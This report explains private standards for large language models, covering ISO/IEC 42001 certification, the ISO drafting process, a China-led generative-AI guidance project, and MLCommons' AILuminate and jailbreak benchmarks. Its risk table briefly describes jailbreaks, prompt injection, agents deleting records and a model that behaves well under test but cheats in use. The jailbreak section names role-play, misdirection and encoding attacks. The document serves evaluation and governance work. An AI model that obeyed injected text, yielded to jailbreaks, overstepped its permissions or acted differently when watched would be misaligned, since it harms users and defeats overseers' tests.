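# Private standards for large language models and the technical risks they address

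## What an AI standard is, who writes one, and which risks it would have to reduce

A standard is a published document that gives people a common way to make, describe or check something. International bodies use a narrower definition. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes this definition as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In everyday use, the word also covers specifications that a company or group of companies publishes without such approval. Most standards are not legally binding. A growing number concern large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to predict what comes next. People use LLMs to answer questions, write code and operate other software.

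Standards for LLMs differ in what they demand. One might require a company to keep a risk register, which lists what could go wrong with its products, with a person responsible for each entry and a date for the next review. An auditor can read the register, interview the staff and confirm that the list is up to date. Another standard might require a model to refuse at least 990 out of 1,000 dangerous requests, which an auditor checks by sending the requests and counting the refusals. A company could meet the register requirement even if its model failed the refusal test. The register is still useful because it may list a danger that nobody has written a test for yet.

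### Five kinds of standard

Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 22989 for AI, only define concepts and terms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. A terminology standard sets no requirements that a model could fail, but tests depend on shared definitions because two laboratories that count "harmful answers" differently cannot compare their results.

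A management-process standard governs how an organisation runs its work, including who approves a release and how staff record risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main example for AI. A company can fail an audit against it, but the standard sets no score that a model must reach.

A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) records a February 2026 panel in India at which Rebecca Weiss, who runs the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, described what this involves. A benchmark, in her account, consists of a taxonomy, a data set and an evaluator that scores the system's behaviour. It estimates how likely a given risky behaviour is under stated conditions but does not establish that the system is safe, so whoever deploys the model has to decide whether that likelihood is low enough.

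A performance threshold is the only kind of standard that can directly fail a bad model, and it needs a test method underneath it. Standards bodies are also more reluctant to write thresholds than any other kind of standard. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, explains in *Role of Standards* (2024) that these bodies hesitate to settle disputes about policy and values, and may lack the means to do so. A standard for bias audits, for instance, might have to specify how much a system's performance may vary by race or gender. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes the same reluctance in European standardisation. It adds that a model's performance is statistical and depends on the setting, so an "appropriate" level of accuracy is harder to specify than the equivalent for a lift or a medical device. Some standards go part of the way. IEEE 7001, cited in *A five-layer framework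 for AI governance* (2025), defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems but sets no general pass mark. As NTIA points out, complying with such a standard therefore does not show that a company has managed its risks acceptably.

Finally, technical protocols set the format in which products exchange messages. Etienne Chaponniere of the chip company Qualcomm told the same panel that a telecoms product cannot ship without complying with them, while AI safety standards tend to arrive after products have been released. A protocol can exclude a product that sends malformed messages, but not a dangerous model that formats its messages correctly. It may still reduce a risk indirectly, for example by requiring a login before a model can open a file.

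In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a guideline, and an auditor can find a breach only of a requirement. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, gives only guidelines.

SC 42 works mainly on concepts and governance. In June 2024, NIST counted 28 published projects, three of them about measurement, and 33 in progress, four of them about measurement. None dealt with measuring the effects on society of AI systems already in use.

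### Formal bodies, consortia and single companies

Formal standards development organisations, such as ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE, adopt documents by consensus. Countries take part in ISO and IEC through national standards bodies. NIST notes that standards organisations in the United States are mainly in the private sector, and that the federal government is one participant among many. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most capable models. He argued on the panel that an open procedure gives a standard a legitimacy that industry or government alone often cannot.

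A formally open standards process does not guarantee balanced participation. NTIA reported that industry dominates AI standard-setting, and calculated that reading the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards its commenters had cited would cost over $1,700. According to Chaponniere, many small AI companies have no staff to spare for committee work and can only accept the finished standard as written.

A consortium is a group of companies and other members that writes specifications under its own rules, usually faster than a formal body does. MLCommons is one example. A formal body can also adopt a specification developed outside it. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a community-led route in which open working groups develop the specification before a formal body takes it up. A single company can also set a standard, either by publishing rules for itself or by selling a product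 so widely that others copy its formats. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that such corporate standards will continue to dominate if formal bodies cannot work faster. It cites the early internet, where the quickly revised TCP/IP protocols outpaced OSI, their more formal rival.

### From proposal to publication at ISO

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the current procedure in the directives for their committees. "Participating members" below are the national bodies that have signed up to work on a given committee.

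| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to begin. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Until the group reaches consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft, sometimes over several rounds. The chair may skip this stage | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
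| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and send comments | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on a final text. If the enquiry draft passed without technical changes, this stage falls away | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Consensus in the earlier stages means that no important interest sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, so a single objector cannot veto a draft.

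At their default lengths, the ballots and one round of comments take 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to draft the standard and answer comments. ISO's project planner offers tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, counted from approval of the proposal. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically unless the committee obtains an extension, which it can do only once and for up to 12 months. Other formal bodies, including IEEE, go through broadly similar stages, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*.

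ISO/IEC 42001 took longer to develop than the planner's slowest track. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent of the AI committee SC 42, records that SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a study justifying it in April 2020. AI Standards Hub's entry *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates the pre-draft stage to August 2020, the draft to November 2022 and publication to December 2023. Publication came almost 40 months after the pre-draft stage and more than four years after SC 42 set up the advisory group. The draft was out for comment three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

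Developers release new models much faster than ISO produces standards. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, an average of one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more in that time. Google's pace was uneven. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) also reported that the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June date. At one release every 19 days, Anthropic and OpenAI would together release about 29 flagship models during ISO's fastest track and about 58 during its slowest.

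Customers switch to new models almost as quickly as labs release them. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of a model in use at six weeks, half the length of a single enquiry ballot.

This gap affects some standards more than others. A list of test prompts becomes outdated as models improve and attackers invent new methods, while a rule that someone must approve each release will still apply to next year's model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, states that either a standard's specific requirements must change as fast as the technology, or its text must stay abstract, with phrases such as "best practices" that offer users and auditors little guidance. On the panel, Meserole proposed keeping the process standard stable and updating the evaluations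 beneath it. That is workable, but detecting a bad model would then depend mostly on the evaluations, which somebody has to maintain.

ISO and IEC have lighter types of document for urgent subjects. A Technical Specification can contain requirements and needs one mandatory eight-week ballot after drafting. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, and a committee may use one to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. A Technical Report contains information but no requirements. According to NIST, these faster documents are less prescriptive and typically reflect less consensus.

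### Certification and accreditation

Conformity assessment means checking whether a standard has been met. A company can do this itself, let a customer do it, or hire an outside auditor. Certification is an outside auditor's written confirmation that the standard has been met. Accreditation is when a separate body examines the auditor and recognises it as competent to certify. ISO and IEC also write standards for auditors, including ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products and ISO/IEC 42006 for those that certify AI management systems, but neither organisation issues certificates itself.

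A certificate can attest only to what the standard contains, so a certificate for a management standard covers only management, even if a company displays it prominently beside a model. Common rules for assessing AI systems themselves came later. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024* (2024), the committee approved a joint working group with ISO's conformity-assessment committee to write a high-level framework for schemes that assess AI systems. Scarce expertise also limits certification. One commenter told NTIA that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models.

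### Why firms adopt standards that no law requires

The most immediate motive is sales. A bank that builds an LLM into its service already has risk controls and needs to know how the developer's controls fit with them. Esther Tetruashvily, who leads AI standards work at OpenAI, told the panel that the lack of a common language for this hinders adoption, and that OpenAI's certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is a signal to customers. Once large buyers write a certificate into their contracts, developers must meet an otherwise voluntary standard to do business with them.

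A company facing a lawsuit can also cite a recognised standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, though a court need not agree. Insurers have a more direct interest in whether a standard works, because they pay for the losses it fails to prevent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers can help write good standards. Their clients, mostly firms that build on or deploy other companies' models, will resist burdensome or irrelevant requirements, so insurers have reason to look for rules that prevent losses at a tolerable cost.

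Regulation is the other large motive. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that lawmakers had already referred to standards that did not yet exist, and that a company that had previously invested little in standards now treated them as a top priority. Meserole gave the example of US states that require developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to have a safety framework but do not specify its contents. Whoever writes the standard then helps decide what the law means in practice. A credible voluntary scheme can also serve as an argument that no law is necessary.

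Barnhart added a reason for companies to act together. Some precautions against extreme risks are expensive, and a company that takes them alone bears a cost its rivals avoid. Yet a serious accident at one company would damage them all. A common standard can raise the minimum level of precaution across companies, provided that those inclined to skip the precautions also sign up.

These motives do not all favour the same kind of standard. A certificate that customers recognise gives a sales team what it needs, whether or not the model fails less often. The insurer's interest is much closer to the public's.

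### Eight technical risks

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* states that a risk-management standard must reduce harm to be credible. Most of the harm from LLMs that standards could address falls into eight categories.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | The model presents something untrue as fact | A lawyer asks for precedents and the model cites a case that no court ever heard |
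| Harmful answers | The model gives help it should refuse, either at once or after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat its training to refuse | A user asks how to make a bomb, gets a refusal, asks again "for a film script" and gets instructions |
| Prompt injection and data leakage | The model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, or reveals private information | Invisible text on a web page tells an assistant to forward the user's emails to a stranger, and it does |
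| Unauthorised actions by agents | An agent, meaning an LLM that acts through software tools, does something nobody permitted | An agent with the job of tidying a database deletes the customer records |
| Poisoning or theft of models | An attacker corrupts the training data, or copies the model itself | Someone plants code samples online that teach a model to write insecure login pages |
| Dangerous cyber or biological capabilities | The model gives people the means to do severe damage that they could not have done alone | A novice uses a model to break into a hospital's network |
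| Misaligned behaviour | The model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and may act differently under test | A coding model follows the rules during evaluation and cheats on its tasks in ordinary use |
| Machine-written text passed off as human | Readers cannot tell that software wrote what they are reading | A seller posts hundreds of generated reviews under invented names |

The headings overlap. A prompt injection, for instance, is one way to make an agent take an unauthorised action. The risks also need different kinds of standard. Question-and-answer tests work for false statements and harmful answers, but they can't show whether a thief could copy the model. That depends on the company's computers and staff, so a security or management standard would be more useful there. Misaligned behaviour is the hardest case, because if a model acts differently when tested, meeting a pass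 mark of 990 refusals out of 1,000 shows only how it behaves in tests.

### Three questions for any standard

What a standard requires depends on its type, on whether it contains the word "shall", and on whether its requirements apply to the company, the model or the software around the model.

Standards differ in who can check compliance. The developer may be the only party with access to the model and the records, or an outside auditor, a customer or a member of the public may be able to repeat the test.

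Evidence that a standard reduces failures would come from a comparison, such as the rate of successful prompt injections before and after companies adopt it, or between companies that follow it and similar ones that do not. The number of certificates measures only adoption. Standards bodies seldom have comparative figures. NIST found that most do not track the impact of their standards at all, although many would like to. The downloads and sales they can count are at best loose proxies for use.

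## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, staff roles, procedures and records through which an organisation controls its work with AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a model developer and a law firm that uses a purchased chatbot can both seek certification. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). According to its introduction, the document avoids specific guidance on management processes, so a company chooses its own methods for managing risk or data quality and must show an auditor that it follows them.

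### What the clauses require

The first three clauses cover the standard's scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and share their numbering and much of their wording with other ISO management standards, including those for quality and information security.

Clause 4 requires the company to identify its role (such as developer, provider or customer) and set the boundary of its management system. The boundary may cover every model the company makes or only one product. If it covers only part of the company, "top management" in the later clauses means the people who run that part, so the chief executive may have no duties under the standard.

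Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, commit to meeting applicable requirements, provide resources and make someone responsible for reporting on how the management system performs.

Clause 6 contains most of the requirements on technical risk. The company first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then needs an assessment method that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. For each risk, staff estimate the consequences for the company, individuals and societies, judge the likelihood where they can, and compare the result with the criteria. A separate impact assessment examines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people outside the company. Jailbreaks are a foreseeable misuse of an LLM, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out.

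The company then selects controls, which are measures meant to change or contain a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them in nine groups. They include recording where training data came from, defining tests and the criteria for using them, keeping event logs while a system is in use, and giving outsiders a way to report harm. One control requires a process for raising concerns about the company's own conduct. Annex B recommends that this process allow anonymous or confidential reports and protect staff from reprisals, but a company can depart from this guidance without giving a justification.

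The company lists the controls it considers necessary in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each one. For example, a firm that only uses another company's model might exclude the controls on training data. Annex A states that organisations need not use every control and may design their own, although Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes certification as requiring compliance with all 38. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any risk that remains.

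The remaining clauses put these decisions into practice:

- **Clause 7** requires competent staff, adequate resources and controlled documents.
- **Clause 8** requires the company to carry out its plans, check that they work, and repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur.
- **Clause 9** requires monitoring, internal audits by people who can be impartial, and a review by top management. The company decides what to measure.
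- **Clause 10** covers correction. When the company finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar failures, and check whether its remedy worked.

The company's own AI objectives have to be measurable only "if practicable".

### Two audits and a three-year certificate

Sigman works for Schellman, a US firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and describes the process from the auditor's side. In Stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, the auditor reads the policies and other documents to judge whether the company is ready. In Stage 2, which usually takes one to three weeks depending on the scope, auditors interview people, observe procedures and collect evidence to check whether staff do what the documents describe. They issue the certificate once the company has dealt with any unmet requirements, which the standard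 calls nonconformities.

The certificate lasts three years, with a full audit due at the end. Shorter surveillance audits follow at 12-month intervals in the second and third years, concentrating on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. At Anthropic and OpenAI's combined pace in 2026, about 19 new flagship models would appear between one surveillance audit and the next, so the auditor has to rely on the company's own procedure for assessing each model.

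According to Sigman, an accreditation body watches an auditing firm conduct an audit and reviews its methods and the competence of its staff before accrediting it, then repeats these checks every year. Unaccredited certificates also exist, and Sigman mentions an organisation that claimed to be the first with a certificate before ISO and IEC had published the final draft.

In July 2025, ISO/IEC published rules specific to these auditors as ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*. The standard supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, and covers conflicts of interest, technical competence, the time an audit must take, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. BSI, the British standards body, says a new certification market needed its own criteria for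 competence. The first certificates for LLM developers predate those criteria. Anthropic announced its certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, and Microsoft announced one four months before.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body, accredits Schellman. The announcement names no products. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the company's programming interface, lists the certificate and sends users of the consumer versions to another article, but this does not show that consumer products fall outside the scope. Confirming the scope requires checking the issued certificate, which is available through Anthropic's online Trust Center.

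OpenAI describes a broader scope. Its *Security & privacy* page states that its management system covers the company's consumer and business AI products and models, in its roles as "AI producer and AI provider". The page displays a badge for the certificate but gives neither the auditor's name nor a date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is little help in confirming whether a particular product is included, because its table matches products to security and privacy audits but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

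IBM's certificate is much narrower. It covers the management system for the company's open-source Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Schellman was again the auditor, and the process took under three months and found no nonconformities. Gauthier and Leist, who both work for IBM, present this as a sign of mature governance. It may be one, but it doesn't measure Granite's answers. They list the models' stress tests and safety benchmarks as work that goes "beyond certification requirements".

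The large cloud companies tend to certify groups of products. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced certificates for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft later added Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue that includes OpenAI models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. An OpenAI model sold through Azure may therefore come under two certificates, one for how OpenAI manages the model's development and another for how Microsoft manages the service. Oracle's certificate covers its portfolio of AI services, according to *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers* (Menhinick and Faini, 2026). The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that Amazon Web Services and Google hold certificates for parts of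 their AI operations.

Microsoft also creates demand for the standard. Sigman reports that its supplier programme requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

### A developer whose model still gives harmful answers

Suppose a developer sends its new model 1,000 dangerous requests, some phrased as jailbreaks, and the model gives harmful help with 40. The company had decided beforehand to accept up to 50. Its managers sign off on the remaining risk and release the model. The table shows how far the standard supports that decision and where an auditor could object, assuming the company's statement of applicability includes the relevant controls.

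| What the developer can show | Clause or control | What would give an auditor grounds to object |
|---|---|---|
| An impact assessment covering users who seek weapons instructions | 6.1.4 and A.5 | The assessment ignores this misuse, although anyone could foresee it |
| A limit of 50 harmful answers per 1,000 requests | 6.1.1 | The company has no criterion for telling acceptable from unacceptable risk |
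| A test plan and its results | A.6.2.4 | The plan exists, but nobody ran the tests |
| A release decision and a signed acceptance of the remaining risk | 6.1.3 and A.6.2.5 | The result was 60, and the company released the model anyway |
| A channel for outsiders to report harm | A.8.3 | The channel does not exist or does not work |
| A record of each failure, its cause and the remedy | 8.3 and 10.2 | The company knew its safeguard had failed and did not review it |

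The 40 harmful answers are not in themselves a nonconformity, because the standard sets no maximum. An auditor who thinks a limit of 50 is too lax can object only on indirect grounds. Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment to align with the company's AI policy, so a limit of 50 would be hard to reconcile with a policy promising that the model will never help with weapons. The auditor could also point to a law or contract with a stricter limit, because the company must commit to meeting applicable requirements. But the first argument fails if the policy is vague, and in many places no law sets a stricter limit.

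If the result had been 60, the company could have held the model back and retrained it. It could also have raised its limit to 70, recorded the reasons and obtained a manager's approval. No clause forbids raising the limit. The auditor would at least find the change in the records and could ask who made it and why, which would be hard at a company that had never written down a limit.

The auditor might also never learn how the model behaves. Interviews, observation and records can show an auditor that a company skipped its tests, but are much less likely to show that the tests were too easy. A separate project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers tests of a model's output.

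### Evidence that certification changes outcomes

No published study appears to compare harmful answers, data leaks or other failures at certified and uncertified AI companies, or at the same company before and after certification. The existing evidence is mostly testimony. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave the firm structure for managing AI risks, security and privacy. This benefit is plausible, but Synthesia has a commercial interest in the certificate, and the claim involves no measurement.

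Among older management standards, which have a longer record, ISO 14001 for environmental management is the closest parallel because it also lets each organisation set its own targets. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the study controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and tried to account for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. This suggests that a process standard can have some effect without a performance threshold, even with the weak monitoring and penalties that the title refers to.

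*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising.

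Neither study randomly assigned companies to certification, so well-run firms may still account for part of the difference. The ISO 14001 result is more encouraging for AI, but it comes from large US factories, which had two advantages that LLM developers mostly lack. The factories measured their emissions in common units and reported them to the government, whereas developers have no agreed public count of harmful answers. The factories also operated under a law with inspectors and penalties, which gave their managers a reason to make the system work. ISO/IEC 42001 will probably improve record-keeping and catch some neglected risks, but the size of any effect on models is unknown.

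### Does a process standard age slowly?

Defenders of process standards argue that such standards remain useful as the technology changes, and the record since ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023 partly supports this. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), which Slovenia published in May 2026, is a European adoption of that standard, and its clauses still make sense for current models.

The list of controls in Annex A is less well suited to LLMs. In October 2024, ten months after publication, SC 42 put a proposal for a new document to a ballot. The form stated that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not provide controls related to the risks of generative AI systems". This slightly overstates the problem, because general controls on testing and monitoring apply to LLMs too, but no control in the annex names jailbreaks, prompt injection or false statements. Clause 6 requires companies to add whatever controls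 they need beyond the annex. A capable developer will do so, but a small firm using the annex as a checklist could miss prompt injection entirely, and its auditor would need to know enough about LLMs to notice.

The other defence is that the standard makes responsibility traceable. If a model causes harm, the records should show who assessed the risk, which controls they rejected and who accepted the risk that remained. One control requires a company to divide responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers, which matters when one firm trains a model and another builds a product on it. This defence is strong inside the company, provided the boundary drawn under clause 4 includes the people who decide on releases. It is weaker for outsiders because the standard requires a company to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so an injured user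 may need a court order to see the records.

### The China-led proposal on generative AI

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator told a press conference that China and several other countries were jointly drafting an international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI. This is the document that SC 42 put to the ballot in 2024. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), on the state news agency's website, 新华网, reports that the regulator described it as the world's first international standard proposal on governing generative AI. The article mentions deepfakes and model poisoning among the risks but does not name the other countries.

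The title matches ISO/IEC TS 25568, which was already well under way. China's national standards body submitted the original proposal, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), in April 2024. The proposal named Qing An of the Chinese technology company Alibaba as project leader. ISO/IEC's later ballot form lists SC 42 itself as the proposer, and voting ran until January 2025. 王 and 曹 (2026), reporting on the same press conference for state television, write that China has nearly 400 experts registered in ISO and IEC's AI work and is represented in every SC 42 working group.

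The project's 2024 plan scheduled the committee draft for August 2025 and publication for January 2027. ISS, Serbia's standards body, lists 8 May 2026 as the start of the committee-draft ballot, more than eight months behind that plan. The document will be a Technical Specification, so it needs only one more mandatory ballot, but publication in January 2027 still looks unlikely.

It addresses the technical risks of LLMs much more closely than Annex A does. ISO's 2024 outline sets eight objectives, including producing accurate content, resisting attacks and avoiding catastrophic harm. The risks it lists include false statements, direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned data, help with malware or weapons, and models that behave differently under human supervision. The outline is also meant to identify who should deal with each risk at each stage of a system's life.

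Two parts of the outline are likely to cause arguments. It calls for generated content to align with "mainstream social values", which governments will interpret very differently. It also describes malicious users as difficult to manage at the model level and assigns that work to the companies that provide platforms and services. This is partly right, since only the platform can suspend an account. But a model's training also affects how easily users can misuse it, and developers have an obvious interest in a text that moves responsibility to someone else.

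The outline had the least detail on remedies. Its contents list places the chapters on risk treatment and controls on the same page, directly before the bibliography. The committee has had two years to expand them. Even a much fuller version would be guidance, as the title indicates. A company could use it to choose better controls for its ISO/IEC 42001 system but could not fail an audit merely for ignoring it.

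## AILuminate and ISO/IEC 42119-8: standard tests of what a model says

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own tests and sets its own limit on harmful answers. In AILuminate, by contrast, the consortium MLCommons supplies the prompts, judges the answers and publishes a grade from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons launched the benchmark in December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0 works.

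### Members and hazard categories

MLCommons is a non-profit that grew out of a community formed in 2018 to measure how fast computers run AI. Its board includes academics and representatives of small and large companies. Anyone could join the working group that built AILuminate. The group's members, mostly researchers and engineers, settled design questions by consensus. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), helped with the work.

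MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that have taken part in the project, alongside universities and research groups such as RAND. Developers have helped to write a test of their own products, and companies that sponsored the project could choose to have their systems included in the first published results. Excluding developers would have deprived the project of much of the available expertise. MLCommons instead keeps the official prompts and the details of the judging confidential.

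The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories in three groups:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- **Non-physical hazards:** non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy and breaches of intellectual property.
- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections. A company can leave these out where they do not matter to its product.

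In most of the crime and weapons categories, a model may describe a danger but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. For example, it may explain what nerve gas does to the body but may not give instructions for making it. The rules are looser for fiction, so one bank robber in a story may encourage another.

For specialised advice, the judges check whether the answer carries a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate. An answer that recommends the wrong dose of a drug can pass if it adds "consult a doctor", while one that gives the right dose without the warning fails. AILuminate therefore tests for harmful answers and does little to detect false statements, except defamatory ones.

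### Hidden prompts and automated judges

Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set and an official set, and only the official set counts towards a grade. Each set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each hazard category. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can ask for the rest.

The prompts imitate naive and knowledgeable users who have malicious intent or a vulnerability such as suicidal thoughts. A naive user asks directly, for example, how to make a bomb. A knowledgeable user adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The prompts do not imitate expert attackers, who would study each refusal and adjust the next attempt.

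Human raters could not read every answer at this scale, so several LLMs judge them together. MLCommons trained some of these judges on answers that people had labelled. Three people rated each of those answers, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules. MLCommons does not disclose how it combines the judges' verdicts into one.

A judge's confidence also affects how its verdict counts. Each judge gives a probability that the answer is safe and a probability that it is unsafe, and MLCommons measures the uncertainty between them as entropy:

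H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of label c. With natural logarithms, a judge that is 99% sure has an entropy of about 0.06, while one that is 60% sure has an entropy of about 0.67. Verdicts with low entropy are more likely to be correct. MLCommons can make a judge stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold. It chose to let as few harmful answers through as possible, even though this meant wrongly flagging many harmless ones.

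### From a violation rate to a grade

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that the judges label as violations. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, which determines every grade except Excellent.

The reference comes from small models that anyone can download, with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). MLCommons takes the two that perform best on the benchmark and uses the worse score. The last column below shows the resulting limits if the reference system violates the rules in 2% of its answers.

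| Grade | Rule | Violation rate with a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but under 3 times the reference rate | 3% to under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

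Suppose that Model A gives 96 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts and Model B gives 408. Their rates are 0.8% and 3.4%, which are 0.4 and 1.7 times the reference rate. Model A gets Very Good and Model B gets Fair.

A year later, better small models lower the reference rate to 1%. Model A and Model B haven't changed, but their ratios are now 0.8 and 3.4, so Model A drops to Good and Model B to Poor. MLCommons intends this because it raises expectations as the technology improves, but it also means that a grade tells readers little without the date and version of the test.

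The overall grade can also hide a weakness in one hazard category. If all 96 of Model A's violations came from the 1,000 prompts about weapons, it would fail 9.6% of those prompts and still get Very Good overall. Its grade for weapons would be Poor if the reference rate there were also 2%. A buyer therefore needs to read the 12 hazard grades too, especially since the overall score counts weapons instructions the same as legal advice without a disclaimer.

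Even a very low violation rate produces many violations in a large service. The benchmark consists of attempts to get harmful content, which most real users don't want. But if a service handled a billion requests and 1% of them resembled the test, it would receive ten million such attempts. An Excellent grade allows at most one violating answer in 1,000, so a model with that grade could give up to 10,000 violating answers. Model A would give 80,000 and Model B 340,000.

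Confirming a rate this low requires a large test. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in one category, and the prompts are a random sample of similar requests, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect result in one category therefore cannot establish that the model meets the 0.1% limit. If the model passes all 12,000 prompts, the corresponding upper bound on its overall violation rate is 0.025%.

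### Grades for 15 systems, and what jailbreaks did to 39

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports grades for 15 named systems tested in English. None got Excellent, and four got Very Good, including two versions of Claude 3.5 and Google's small Gemma 2 9b. Eight got Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two Mistral models got Fair, and OLMo, an older open model that MLCommons included as a control, got Poor.

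MLCommons also tested the two Mistral models with a filter that checks their output, and both models' grades rose from Fair to Good. This is evidence that the benchmark can detect the effect of a safeguard. MLCommons offers no comparison to show whether better-graded systems also cause fewer incidents in ordinary use.

The jailbreak benchmark, which MLCommons released as version 0.5 in October 2025, repeats the safety test under attack. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers first measure how a system handles the ordinary hazardous prompts, then apply techniques such as role-play, misdirection and encoding, which disguises the text of a request. The same judge labels both sets of answers, and the difference between the two scores is the "resilience gap".

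Under jailbreak attacks, the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points for 39 text systems and by 25.27 points for five systems that also accept images. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 text systems got a lower grade under attack, six of them by two levels, and none got a grade above Good.

"Good" is a generous grade in this setting, because a system can earn it while giving violating answers to more than a fifth of the prompts. The published grade boundaries are violation rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times a reference rate of about 15.4%. The judge may inflate the measured rates by wrongly flagging some answers, and MLCommons plans to improve its accuracy.

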